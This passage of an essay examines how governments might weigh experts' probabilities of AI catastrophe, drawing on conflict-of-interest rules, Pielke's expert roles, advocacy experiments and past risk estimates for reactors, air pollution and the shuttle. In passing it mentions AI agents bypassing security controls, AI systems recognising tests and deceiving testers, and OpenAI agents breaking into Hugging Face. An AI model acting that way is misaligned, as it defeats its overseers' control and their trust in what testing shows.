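Severin Field (2025) looked more directly for the sources of disagreement in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, a survey of 111 AI experts. The experts fell into two clusters, one that saw AI as a controllable tool and another that saw it as an uncontrollable agent. While 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek things like resources and self-preservation. The least concerned experts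 were the least familiar with such concepts.

Field suggests that better explanations of the basic ideas would help, but people's views of the risk could instead shape how much they learn about it. People who find a subject silly don't read about it, and people who join a worried community learn its vocabulary. The 2023 adversarial collaboration is a better test. Its skeptics hardly changed their estimates after weeks of studying the arguments, so ignorance can't fully explain low estimates.

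### How other bodies handle conflicted experts

Other fields have had to use experts with a stake in their subject for decades. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, adopted a conflict-of-interest policy in 2011. Its authors must disclose professional, financial and other interests that could significantly impair their objectivity or give someone an unfair advantage. The policy counts a strong opinion as a bias, not a conflict, if the author doesn't stand to gain from it. The IPCC deals with bias by choosing author teams with a range of views.

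Distinguishing conflicts of interest from perspectives would be useful when weighing estimates of AI risk. Owning shares in Anthropic would count as a conflict, while belonging to the effective altruism movement would usually count as a perspective that a panel should balance with others. A salary from a safety charity is harder to classify because it depends partly on believing that AI is dangerous.

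The US Food and Drug Administration asks committees of outside experts whether to approve drugs. A member with a financial interest in the decision must normally stay out of it, but the agency can grant a waiver when it needs that person's expertise. Peter Lurie and colleagues (2006) examined 221 meetings held between 2001 and 2004. At 73% of them, at least one member or voting consultant disclosed a conflict, and only 1% of members were recused. Excluding everyone with a conflict would not have changed the outcome at any meeting.

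Genevieve Pham-Kanter (2014) studied 15 years of votes and found a clearer effect. Members with financial ties only to the company seeking approval had about 1.5 times the odds of voting in its favor, compared with members who had no ties. Members who served on advisory boards only for that company had about five times the odds. Members with ties to both the company and its competitors showed no significant bias. The number of ties therefore seems to matter less than whether they are all to the same company.

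Disclosure by itself may do harm. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore (2005) asked people to estimate the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more when the estimate was too high. When they had to disclose this, they suggested even higher values, and the people they advised didn't discount the advice enough to compensate. Advisers may have felt free to exaggerate once they had given a warning. But in later experiments by Sunita Sah and Loewenstein (2014), advisers who could avoid a conflict often did so if they knew they would have to disclose it.

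The listeners in the coin experiment at least knew which way to correct. An FDA official does too, because a drug company always wants approval. But an official who learns that a witness owns Anthropic shares can't tell whether to adjust the witness's p(doom) up or down. For AI, balancing the panel and separating roles therefore look more useful than discounting estimates. At the FDA, the drug company presents its evidence but doesn't vote. Congress could similarly have AI company staff testify about what they have seen, while people without shares or company salaries, from both sides of the debate, estimate the risk. Strict recusal at the hearing would be a mistake, because it would exclude nearly everyone who has worked with the newest models.

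### A motive doesn't refute an argument

One objection to discussing motives is that a claim can be true whoever benefits from it. Seatbelt manufacturers profit from the fear of car crashes, but the danger is real. The objection is correct about arguments. Jacobin's article, for example, also argues that language models have no more goals of their own than a thermostat has, so it makes no sense to fear what they might want. Timothy Gowers made a similar argument to Eliezer Yudkowsky and now counts it among the objections that already have standard replies. A reader can judge the argument and the replies without knowing the magazine's politics or Yudkowsky's book sales.

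Someone who accepts a probability such as "more than 10%" without hearing the reasons is relying entirely on the speaker, so the speaker's money, career and friends are relevant evidence. They matter less as the speaker gives more reasons that other people can check. Hubinger's statement that Anthropic has no plan for aligning a superintelligence falls between these cases, because the company could publicly disprove it by publishing a plan if it had one.

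## Should a researcher who gives a probability also campaign?

A researcher who owns no shares and is under no pressure from an employer may still want a particular law. Many people who state a high p(doom) also ask governments to act on it, and critics often treat the campaigning as a reason to ignore the number. Climate scientists have argued for decades about whether to campaign, and their dispute has produced useful vocabulary and some experiments.

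### Four roles for an expert

In *The Honest Broker* (2007), the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. set out four roles for experts. He summarizes them in a newsletter, *Making sense of science in policy and politics*. The AI examples in the table are hypothetical.

| Role | What the expert does | Example from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Pure scientist | Does research and stays out of policy | Publishes a study of how models learn to deceive, and stops there |
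| Science arbiter | Answers decision-makers' factual questions | Tells a committee how often a model broke out of its test environment |
| Issue advocate | Tries to narrow the choice, often to one option | Asks Congress to ban superintelligence |
| Honest broker | Clarifies or widens the range of options | Compares a ban, licensing, liability and no new law |

Pielke compares the honest broker to a travel website, which shows people where they could go and leaves the choice to them. He thinks a democracy needs all four roles, including open advocacy, but he objects to a fifth type, the stealth issue advocate, who campaigns for a policy while claiming only to report the science. In the book's last chapter, Pielke (2007) argues that this kind of advocacy threatens the other roles. He warns that people will stop using scientific findings if they come to see them as an extension of scientists'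 politics.

A p(doom) can easily become stealth advocacy because it sounds like a science arbiter's answer. Suppose two senators accept a 10% risk of extinction, but one wants a ban and the other wants the United States to build superintelligence first because she thinks a Chinese system would be more dangerous. A researcher who tells them that a 10% risk requires a pause on AI has added his own views about China, the benefits of AI and how much risk is tolerable. He is entitled to those views, but the senators should know that they are not part of the estimate.

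### Tornadoes and abortion

Pielke uses two imaginary meetings to explain when each role fits. In one, fifty people in an auditorium hear that a tornado is coming and must decide whether to shelter in the basement. They all want to survive, so information about the tornado will probably settle the matter. In the other, the same people must decide whether to permit abortion in their community. Research will not make them agree, because they disagree about values. Problems arise when scientists treat a disagreement about values as if information could settle it.

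Almost nobody wants extinction from AI, just as almost nobody in an auditorium wants a tornado to hit it. But the people in the auditorium can check the weather radar and easily go to the basement, whereas AI experts disagree about whether the danger exists, and stopping AI development could mean giving up a great deal, including medical advances. An official therefore needs an arbiter to answer factual questions and a broker to lay out the options. Pielke thinks a single person can rarely fill either role in a heated dispute, so he recommends committees.

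A reviewer in American Scientist (2008) objected that this scheme's line between the two kinds of politics moves as knowledge grows, and argued that experts sometimes serve the public best by narrowing the options. In Britain, the Warnock Commission of 1984 proposed allowing research on human embryos only up to 14 days, which gave both sides a limit they could accept. An AI committee might similarly agree on one dangerous experiment that no company should run, even if its members never agree on a p(doom).

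The New Atlantis' *Devaluing Science* adds that Pielke puts too much of the blame on scientists. Under the US Clean Air Act, a finding that a pollutant endangers health automatically triggers regulation, so companies and campaigners fight over the finding. A law that took effect whenever a panel's median p(doom) passed 5% would have the same flaw, because everyone with an interest in the law would try to influence who sat on the panel.

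4S's *From Honest Brokers to Thoughtful Partisans?* questions whether anyone can be a neutral broker. It favors the political scientist Charles Lindblom's "thoughtful partisan", who admits to serving some interests and values but tries to help people solve a problem together. This is a reasonable standard for AI researchers, because most of them care whether humanity survives.

### Can a probability be free of values?

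The dispute behind Pielke's roles goes back at least to 1953, when the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists have to make value judgments. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so scientists must decide when it is strong enough to accept the hypothesis, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. We rightly demand more evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

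Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists can report probabilities and let other people decide what to do, so they don't need to accept or reject hypotheses. A scientist who tests a vaccine may not know whether it will be given to children or to animals, and the two uses call for different levels of confidence. If the scientist reports only the probability that the vaccine is safe, each user can apply their own standard.

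Stating a p(doom) looks like Jeffrey's solution. In a September 2026 post, Evan Hubinger gave a probability of "more than 10%" without asking for any law. If Jeffrey was right, officials with very different values could all use such a number, and it wouldn't matter much whether the person who gave it also campaigned.

Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who settles on a probability has accepted the hypothesis that this probability is correct. Joseph Carlsmith, for example, had to publish one central estimate although his own moved between 1% and 10%. Jeffrey's defenders can answer that holding a degree of belief is different from accepting a claim about it, much as feeling cold is different from accepting a thermometer reading. That seems right for private beliefs, but speakers choose which estimate to make public, and their fears can influence that choice.

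Katie Steele argued in 2012 that scientific advisers have to fit their beliefs into whatever form policymakers ask for. IPCC authors, for instance, use "likely" for a probability of at least 66% and "very likely" for at least 90%. A scientist whose belief is vaguer than the scale has to decide which way to round it, which means judging which mistake would be worse.

A small calculation shows how much this could matter for AI. Suppose a researcher thinks that every figure from 2% to 20% has an equal claim to be the right estimate, but a journalist wants one number. If the researcher considers each point of understatement three times as bad as a point of overstatement, the best answer is the figure with three-quarters of the range below it:

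2% + 0.75 × 18 points = 15.5%

A researcher with the same evidence who considers overstatement three times as bad should answer

2% + 0.25 × 18 points = 6.5%

Their answers differ by a factor of more than two solely because their values differ. That effect is large, but far smaller than the gap between the worried and skeptical groups in the 2023 adversarial collaboration, whose medians of 20% and 0.12% differ by a factor of more than 160. Choices about how to report a belief are therefore unlikely to explain most of the disagreement. Under a proper scoring rule, both researchers would also lose this freedom, because they would expect to score best by reporting the average of the range, 11%, but nobody scores posts on X.

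Heather Douglas has argued that values enter much earlier, when scientists decide what to count as evidence. In one example, three groups of pathologists examined the same slides of rat livers from a dioxin study, and each counted a different number of tumors. The pathologists had to decide whether borderline cases were tumors, and missing a real tumor has different consequences from reporting a false one. AI researchers face borderline cases too. When an agent goes around a security control to finish its task, one researcher may record an attempt to gain power and another may record excessive persistence. Both could then follow Jeffrey's advice and still report different probabilities.

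Douglas argues that values may influence how much evidence a scientist demands, but may never replace it. A researcher may investigate a faint sign of deception because the stakes are high, but wanting a ban on superintelligence doesn't justify believing that the risk is 20%.

Gregor Betz defended Jeffrey's side in 2013, arguing that scientists can avoid these value judgments by hedging their claims until nobody could reasonably doubt them. Geoffrey Hinton has done this by saying that the chance of an AI takeover is more than 1% and less than 99%. But that range is compatible with almost every policy position, from modest precautions to an immediate ban. Hubinger's "more than 10%" would be more useful, but LeCun and many superforecasters doubt it, so it doesn't meet Betz's standard. At present, probably no claim about the chance of extinction from AI is both beyond reasonable doubt and precise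 enough to guide policy.

Betz's advice does work for some of the evidence behind the estimates. A researcher can report what an agent did, what its instructions were and which controls it bypassed, without deciding whether to call the behavior power-seeking. An official can then distinguish the observations from the researcher's judgment.

### Does campaigning make people trust a scientist less?

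Many scientists avoid advocacy because they fear for their credibility. John Kotcher and colleagues at George Mason University tested this fear in an experiment on 1,235 Americans, as described by Jacobs, in *Scientists Can Also Be Advocates Without Losing Credibility*. Participants read a short biography of a fictional Dr. Dave Wilson, introduced as either a climate scientist or a television station's chief meteorologist. They then read one of six Facebook posts, chosen at random. In these posts, Wilson

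- reported that carbon dioxide in the atmosphere had passed 400 parts per million;
- added the risks and impacts of climate change;
- discussed the pros and cons of two policies;
- urged action without naming any;
- called for limits on emissions from power plants; or
- called for more nuclear power plants.

Wilson lost credibility only when he called for nuclear power. Most of the other messages had no significant effect on trust in him or in climate scientists generally. Kotcher's team suggested that readers objected to nuclear power rather than to advocacy itself, since just over half of Americans opposed new nuclear plants at the time.

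The experiment, run in the summer of 2014, has considerable limits. About 200 people read each post, so the study could easily have missed a loss of credibility smaller than about 0.3 standard deviations. Participants saw a single post, which is very different from years of campaigning. In The Conversation's *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust?*, one of Kotcher's co-authors notes that none of the statements was openly partisan and that Wilson was an older white man, who may lose less credibility by advocating than other scientists would. Eos' *Scientist credibility unhurt by climate advocacy, study suggests* adds that the team didn't test op-eds, rallies or statements by institutions. According to *Public may be more accepting of advocacy* (2017), the climate scientist Simon Donner warned in a commentary that researchers should not take the result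 as a "green light" to say anything they like.

Kotcher's team then tested other topics in *Controversy matters* (Beall, Myers and colleagues, 2017), giving 2,453 Americans an op-ed by the same fictional Wilson about flu, marijuana, severe weather or climate change. Some versions only described the danger, while others also proposed a law. Calling for compulsory annual flu shots lowered Wilson's credibility by 0.38 points on an eight-point scale. But for severe weather, even the more controversial proposal raised it by 0.26 points, and for climate change, a mild proposal for public warnings raised it by 0.29. In four of the eight comparisons, the proposal made no statistically significant difference, so the policy and the topic again seem to matter more than the act of advocating.

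*The effect of advocacy on perceived credibility of climate scientists* (van Sebille, Weel and colleagues, 2026) reports a Dutch experiment that used Pielke's categories. The researchers showed 996 people an article about replacing garden tiles with plants, written in the style of either a science arbiter or an issue advocate. Readers found the advocate slightly more credible, mostly because he seemed to care more, but his readers felt no more inclined to change their gardens. Readers who worried little about climate change trusted the advocate less than the arbiter, while worried readers trusted him more. That difference was small for gardens, but it could be much larger for a ban on superintelligence.

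Studies of more disruptive advocacy have found mixed results. *Out of the labs and into the streets*, by Dablander, Sachisthal and Aron, examined how 2,856 Americans reacted to scientists who endorsed or joined climate protests. Euronews (2025) reported that the findings suggest scientists can protest without losing credibility. But *Navigating the Credibility Risks of Environmental Scientists’ Activism* found, in two experiments with 491 and 636 participants, that people rated activist climate scientists as less competent and more hypocritical.

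Party politics seems riskier. The journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for president in 2020, and *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19* describes a later experiment in which some participants read about the endorsement. Trump supporters who read about it trusted *Nature* less and rated US scientists in general as less informed and less impartial. Biden supporters showed no significant gain in trust. AI researchers who appear at events with only one party could therefore damage trust in colleagues who never endorsed anyone.

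### How advice is phrased

Post and Bienzeisler (2024), in *The Honest Broker versus the Epistocrat*, ran the experiment that is probably most useful for an AI researcher, because every scientist in it recommended a policy. About 2,000 Germans took part in each of three studies, on closing schools during the pandemic, banning domestic flights and shooting wolves. Some read about an "epistocrat", who claimed that the findings proved what politicians had to do. Others read about an "honest broker", who reported the same findings and drew the same conclusion from them, but added that other considerations mattered and that society should debate them. (This is looser than Pielke's definition, since his honest broker sets out several options.)

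The second style raised trust in the scientist by about 0.4 points on a seven-point scale when the topic was flights or wolves, but made little or no difference when it was schools. The gains were generally largest among people who disagreed with the recommendation, which is the audience a campaigner most needs. But agreement with the recommendation affected trust far more than style did. Someone who strongly favored flight restrictions trusted the scientist who proposed a ban about 2.3 points more than someone who strongly opposed them.

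None of these experiments involved an AI researcher or a probability of extinction. The nearest parallel may be the health-risk expert's call for compulsory flu shots, a costly and controversial demand that reduced the expert's credibility. Unlike the fictional Dr. Wilson, many AI researchers also work for the companies they warn about.

The experiments also measure whether readers believe a scientist, not whether they should. Messling, Lu and van Eck interviewed 47 climate scientists for *Advocacy* and found that some worried about impartiality, while others saw warning the public as a duty. Impartiality matters more for an official who wants to use a p(doom). A researcher who has spent two years demanding a ban because they put the risk at 20% will be embarrassed to announce that they now put it at 2%. An official can check for this by asking campaigners for their earlier estimates and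 why those estimates changed. An estimate that has only ever moved in the campaign's favor deserves less weight.

### Kokotajlo before the Senate

Daniel Kokotajlo's testimony of 30 September 2026 combined forecasting and advocacy in five minutes. In the German experiment's terms, his style was much closer to the broker's than the epistocrat's. He prefaced his 50% forecast of automated AI research with "I personally would guess". He then gave reasons for concern that others can examine, such as AI systems' growing ability to recognize when someone is testing them. He made what he called "policy recommendations" only after that, and said openly that he thought the government should intervene.

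In Pielke's terms, he was an open issue advocate rather than a stealth one. The senators could accept his forecast and reject his proposals. They also had good reason to treat the two proposals differently, because his call for transparency depends very little on his probabilities. He complained that OpenAI had let METR examine only one of several incidents and had given it six days on the premises. Even a senator who thinks the risk of extinction is tiny might want to know what happened in the other incidents.

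His proposal to cut the companies' research computing, for example to 10% of their total, needs much more support. The 50% forecast doesn't show that such a cut is better than a smaller one, a licensing system or stricter liability. An honest broker would have compared these options. Five minutes is too short for that, so the committee needs to get the comparison from someone else.

Kokotajlo offered the senators a way to check whether the companies are really slowing down. He argued that the trend in their progress towards automating research will bend downwards if they are, but not if they are only talking about it. Lindblom would probably have approved, because skeptics of Kokotajlo's forecast can use the same test.

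### The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report is the field's closest equivalent to Pielke's committee. Governments commissioned it after the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park. More than 100 experts worked on the second edition, published in February 2026, with advice from a panel nominated by over 30 countries and international organizations. It reviews the evidence on what AI systems can do, what risks they pose and how well safeguards work. Because it doesn't recommend a particular policy, it is mainly a science arbiter, with some brokering in its review of possible safeguards.

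The 2026 edition gives no probability of its own for an AI catastrophe. Five months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, it concluded that current systems lacked the abilities needed for loss of control but were improving in relevant areas, and that experts disagree widely about how likely such a disaster is.

Leaving out a number avoids false precision and makes agreement among 100 people much easier. But an official who reads only that experts disagree can't tell whether their estimates range from 1% to 3% or from 0.1% to 50%. A future edition could print the spread of estimates from several surveys, with each question's exact wording, without endorsing any of them. The IPCC attaches probabilities to many of its findings, so a body of this kind can use numbers. But the IPCC usually has measurements and models to base them on, which the AI panel mostly lacks.

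The report's chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, told an Australian interviewer in 2023 that he saw about a 20% chance of catastrophe. In October 2025 he signed a public call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. He could be steering the report towards his own views, and committees don't rule this out. Issues in Science and Technology's *Can Science Policy Advice Be Disinterested?* notes that Pielke has accused even the IPCC of stealth advocacy. But Bengio's views are public, he has many co-authors, and the report doesn't present his 20% as a finding. Keeping assessment and advocacy in separate documents seems better than asking the most knowledgeable people to have no opinions.

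### Should researchers keep their numbers to themselves?

Some critics object to publishing the number even without a campaign. Gold called Hubinger's statement "wildly irresponsible", because people assume that an expert's probability is based on evidence. He doesn't object to researchers explaining how AI could go wrong, as long as they leave out the percentage. In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, Shendruk (2026) calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign" and argues that it draws attention away from present harms, such as deepfake scams.

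Others worry about what frightened people will do. The software engineer Bryan Cantrill, who also criticized Hubinger's post, has long argued that extinction claims support drastic policies. In *Intelligence is not Enough* (2023), he called a pause on AI development "brazenly authoritarian". Tech Policy Press' *Less apocalyptic rhetoric can help mitigate anti-tech violence* accepts that companies should be open about risks, but warns that apocalyptic language from executives can push people towards actions they wouldn't otherwise take. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's Dario Amodei argues that sensational voices in 2023 and 2024 demanded extreme action without the evidence to justify it, causing a political backlash that made the subject more polarized.

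These are reasons to speak carefully, but silence can also mislead the public. If five researchers put the risk at 1% and another five put it at 15%, their average is 8%. But if the second group decides that its number is too alarming to publish, the public hears only 1% and concludes that the experts agree. A rule against giving numbers would have to apply equally to people who say the risk is practically zero, and even then it wouldn't stop anyone from calling extinction fears absurd.

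Replacing the number with words doesn't solve the problem either. If the head of alignment science at a leading company thinks the risk is above 10% and says only that it is serious, most listeners will assume he means a much lower risk. Jacob Coxon complained that the people building AI already sound calmer in the press than in private, and Gold's advice would widen that gap.

Gold is right, though, that many people will mistake a hunch for a measurement. The speaker can reduce that risk by giving the basis of the number in the same sentence, as in "My gut feeling, which no data can confirm, is that the chance is above 10%." A caveat in a later sentence is less effective, since most retellings of Hubinger's post left out his remark that the risk from present models was low. Even a careful speaker can't control how others report the claim. Shendruk quotes Hubinger's "within the next decade"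 correctly and then, a few lines later, criticizes him for a 10% chance "by 2030".

Adding a policy demand would not have satisfied everyone, but Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, criticized Coxon for raising the alarm without explaining what anyone should do about it. Breakthrough Institute's *What Role for Experts in the Climate Debate?* raises the question of whether scientists who believe society is in danger have a moral duty to promote a solution. If there is such a duty, it falls more naturally on people who know something about the solutions. An alignment researcher may understand why a model deceives its testers but have no idea whether an export control would work. That researcher can honestly give an estimate, explain what would change it, and leave the choice of law to others.

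The duty to give a number is strongest when someone with authority asks for it. A researcher doesn't deceive anyone by never posting a p(doom). But a senator might ask a researcher testifying under oath how likely he thinks it is that his company's work will kill everyone. If he thinks the probability is more than 10%, answering "it's hard to say" would be true but misleading.

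## How have governments used expert probabilities in other fields?

A senator who asks an AI researcher for a probability can learn from US agencies, which have used expert probabilities for nuclear power, air pollution and spaceflight for decades. The results have been mixed. The experts usually knew their subject, and much of the trouble came from how other people used their numbers.

### An accident that had never happened

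In the early 1970s the US Atomic Energy Commission wanted to convince the public that a serious reactor accident was very unlikely. No commercial reactor had ever had one, so the commission could not estimate the probability by counting past accidents. In 1972 it recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, to calculate the probability instead. Stephen Hanauer, one of the commission's technical advisers, found the plan persuasive but wondered whether they should dare to attempt it, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*.

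Rasmussen's team of about 60 people took three years and spent about $4 million. They drew event trees, which start from a failure, such as a broken cooling pipe, and follow what happens as each safety system works or fails. For each safety system they drew a fault tree, which works backwards from the system's failure to the pumps, valves and human mistakes that could cause it. The team had data on many of these small failures and used it to calculate the probability of the large one.

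In October 1975, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the *Reactor Safety Study*, which put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, with an uncertainty of a factor of five in either direction. Its executive summary compared reactors with other dangers and estimated that, with 100 plants running, a reactor accident that killed 1,000 people was about as likely as a meteorite strike that killed the same number.

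Critics attacked the calculations, and in 1977 the NRC appointed a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, praised the method but couldn't tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low, only that the error ranges were much too narrow. On The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, Lewis told the host it was "exactly right" that the findings might be correct but nobody could measure whether they were.

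One of their examples concerns control rods, which shut a reactor down. Rasmussen's team needed the probability that three neighboring rods would all fail. A single rod had a failure probability of about 1 in 10,000. If rods fail independently, the probability for all three is 10⁻¹². If one failure in a hundred takes the other rods with it, the probability is 10⁻⁶. The team didn't know which was closer to the truth and took the geometric mean:

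√(10⁻¹² × 10⁻⁶) = 10⁻⁹

An ordinary average would have given 5 × 10⁻⁷, 500 times higher. Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness "boggles the mind". An official who pools estimates of AI risk must also choose between averages, though in the earlier example of five AI experts the choice changed the answer only by a factor of four.

The review group didn't object to personal probabilities as such. They pointed out that racetrack odds are also personal probabilities, and match the results remarkably well over time. Rasmussen's engineers had used personal probabilities for single steps in an accident, mostly kinds of steps they had experience with, and none had given one for a core melt as a whole. The group worried most about steps nobody had experience with, such as the steel vessel around the core bursting.

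### The total and the ranking

In January 1979, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission told Congress that it no longer endorsed the executive summary of the Reactor Safety Study and considered the study's overall risk figure unreliable (NRC 1979). It ordered its staff not to use the study's probabilities as the main basis for any regulatory decision. Staff could still use the probabilities to compare designs, and the study's methods to rank possible accidents where the data were good enough.

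Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The accident involved a small loss of coolant and operator errors, both of which Rasmussen's team had identified as important contributors to the risk. Six months earlier, Lewis's group had complained that the NRC's research and inspection priorities didn't adequately reflect those findings. Thomas Wellock, the agency's historian, writes in the NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study* that the accident rescued the method, and that by 1982 the NRC was using it to set priorities and review designs. He thinks it became more useful once nobody needed it to prove that reactors were safe.

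The accident is evidence against the study's central estimate of 1 in 20,000, but a single event can't settle whether the estimate was wrong. Lewis's group had counted about 660 reactor-years of experience in the US and abroad. The chance of a core melt in that time was about 3% on the central estimate and about 15% at the top of the study's stated range. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, from the electricity industry's research institute, argues that the study's numbers were probably too pessimistic.

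Frank von Hippel, a member of the review group, raised a more basic doubt. He questioned whether the method could ever justify high confidence in a probability far below the limit set by experience. If 660 reactor-years pass without a core melt, the record alone rules out only rates above about 1 in 220 per year (at 95% confidence). An estimate as low as 1 in 20,000 depends on the model. An official could raise the same doubt about a forecaster who puts the risk of extinction from AI at one in a million, since a few years of experience with advanced AI can't support a number that low.

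### Twelve experts on fine particles

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) needed to estimate how many deaths it would prevent by reducing the fine particles people breathe in from engines and power plants. Preventing these deaths accounted for 85% to 95% of the dollar benefits in several of the agency's largest analyses, so an error in the estimate would distort almost the whole calculation. In 2002 a committee of the National Research Council recommended formally interviewing experts wherever the data were limited or conflicting.

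The EPA hired the consulting firm Industrial Economics, whose *Expanded Expert Judgment Assessment of the Concentration-Response Relationship* (2006) describes the work. Other researchers nominated the experts, which limited the agency's influence over the panel. The twelve participants were eight epidemiologists, three toxicologists and a physician. They received a book of background material, attended a workshop and then each gave an interview of about eight hours.

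The interviewers first asked each expert how particles might kill people, which studies the expert trusted and what could have biased those studies. They then asked by what percentage annual adult deaths in the US would fall if the average concentration of particles fell by one microgram per cubic meter. Each expert gave five values, ranging from one they thought had a 5% chance of being above the true figure to one they thought had a 95% chance. Software plotted the result, and the expert adjusted it until it matched the views they had expressed during the day.

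At a second workshop, the organizers showed everyone's answers without names and did not try to bring them closer together. Experts could revise their answers privately if they explained why. Four did, but only one of them changed the range.

Ten of the twelve experts thought it at least 90% likely that fine particles cause early deaths. The other two said 70% and 35%. The experts' middle estimates of the effect ranged from 0.7% to 1.6%, or roughly 17,000 to 38,000 fewer deaths a year at the time. No single expert changed the pooled result by more than 8%, whereas in the example of five AI experts, the most worried expert's estimate accounted for three-quarters of the average.

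*Expert judgment on the mortality impact of ambient fine particulate matter* reports that the experts' answers suggested larger effects and more uncertainty than the EPA had usually assumed. The wider ranges are a good sign, because experts can allow for possible flaws in a study as well as the chance variation covered by its published margin of error.

The EPA commissioned the interviews to describe the uncertainty in its estimates of benefits, and stated on the cover that it intended them solely for that purpose. Nobody asked the twelve experts whether to tighten a pollution limit. The EPA's *Summary of Expert Opinions on the Existence of a Threshold* (2010) later used their answers as evidence on whether there is a safe level of exposure. Only one of the twelve had included such a level in his estimate, and he was 50% sure it existed.

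In January 2026 the EPA stopped putting a dollar value on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone. Its 2024 proposal for new power plant turbines had estimated benefits of up to $670 million, but the final rule gave no figure, according to E&E News' *EPA drops consideration of life-saving impacts from air pollution rule*. The agency said its past practices had often given the public "a false sense of precision", and a spokesperson said it still considers health effects it doesn't monetize (Axios, *The fallout from EPA's pollution shift*, 2026). Resources for the Future's *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* disputes the agency's reasoning.

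The EPA was criticizing its past practice in general, and the twelve interviews were an attempt to correct that same fault by fully describing the uncertainty. Dropping the estimate doesn't make the analysis more modest. It now gives a dollar figure for the rule's costs but none for its benefits, and readers can easily take the missing figure as zero.

### Engineers and managers at NASA

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people on board. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated. His *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* reported that NASA staff's estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew on any one flight ranged from roughly 1 in 100, from working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, from management. If management had been right, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years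 and expected to lose only one.

The record of earlier rockets did not support management's figure. Feynman noted that 121 out of nearly 2,900 flights had failed, about 1 in 25. He thought great care might bring the rate below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000. He suggested that managers may have given their figure to reassure the government and keep NASA's funding, or may have believed it because they hardly communicated with their engineers. Either way, he wrote, the figure encouraged ordinary citizens to fly in a dangerous machine. One of them was Christa McAuliffe, a schoolteacher who died on *Challenger*.

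The shuttle program ended in 2011 after 135 flights and two losses. If the chance of losing a shuttle was 1 in 100 per flight, the probability of at least two losses was about 39%. If it was 1 in 100,000, as management estimated, the probability was about one in a million. NASA changed the shuttle after *Challenger*, so the risk wasn't constant, but no reasonable adjustment for that would make management's estimate plausible.

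Officials can learn more about risk at an AI company by asking people at several levels separately. NASA's staff disagreed by a factor of a thousand, and a senator who had asked the agency for one official number would never have learned this. Believing the technical staff and ignoring the executives doesn't carry over neatly to AI companies, because at Anthropic, Dario Amodei's estimate is as high as 25% and concern reportedly rises with seniority.

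### The IPCC's two scales

The IPCC has to express the uncertainty of hundreds of findings. According to the IPCC's *Annex A* (2010), the three working groups behind its 2007 report did this differently. One relied mostly on probabilities, one mixed probabilities with ratings of confidence, and one described the evidence in words. After a meeting in July 2010, *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) gave all of that report's authors the same two scales.

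The likelihood scale attaches words to ranges of probability. The confidence scale runs from "very low" to "very high". According to the IPCC's *Technical Summary*, it grades the agreement and evidence behind a finding, which can include theory, data, models or expert judgment. The grade isn't a probability. Andrew Lohn has much the same aim in proposing to record experts' ignorance separately from their p(doom).

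The IPCC's likelihood scale would work badly for AI. For each of three estimates of AI risk, the table shows the narrowest of the scale's seven standard terms that fits.

| IPCC term | Probability | AI estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% | Superforecasters in 2022: 0.38% for extinction by 2100 |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | AI experts in 2022: 3% for extinction by 2100 |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | Geoffrey Hinton: 10% to 20% for a takeover |

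An author following these rules could call a one-in-seven chance of an AI takeover "unlikely". The lowest term covers both 1 in 100 and 1 in a billion. That is precise enough for most findings about heat waves or rainfall, but a government would want to treat a 1% chance of extinction very differently from a one-in-a-billion chance.

The IPCC's writing teams also found it hard to combine the confidence and likelihood scales. In the fifth report, different teams related the two in different ways, often without explaining how. Readers can't always tell whether "likely" already allows for weak evidence.

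### What people hear in a word

David Budescu and colleagues tested how the public understands the IPCC's terms, using 25 samples from 24 countries. One test sentence described more frequent heat waves and heavy rain as "very likely". The IPCC uses that term for a probability above 90%, but the vast majority of participants took it to mean around 70%, Fordham University reports. People understood the terms better when the researchers printed the numerical range beside them. For the most extreme terms, twice as many people gave answers matching the IPCC's meaning as when they saw the words alone.

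Verma, Howgego and Padma report that even with the figures in front of them, only 40% of people gave matching answers. Budescu suspected that some couldn't fully set aside their own opinion of how likely the event was.

Study participants generally interpreted the IPCC's probability terms as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. This makes a "very likely" danger sound less probable than intended, but should make a "very unlikely" one sound more probable. If an official says "very unlikely" instead of "3%" to avoid alarming people about extinction, the public may think the risk is well above 3%.

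Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, built verbal probability scales from evidence of how people understand each phrase. Readers understood these scales better than those used by the IPCC, the US National Intelligence Council and British defense intelligence.

Describing odds in words can also mislead presidents. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, US military planners privately put its chance of success at about 30%, but they wrote to President Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance of success". The general who drafted the report later said the planners had expected people to read this as "not too good", but Friedman, Baker and colleagues write that Kennedy took it to mean the odds were favorable.

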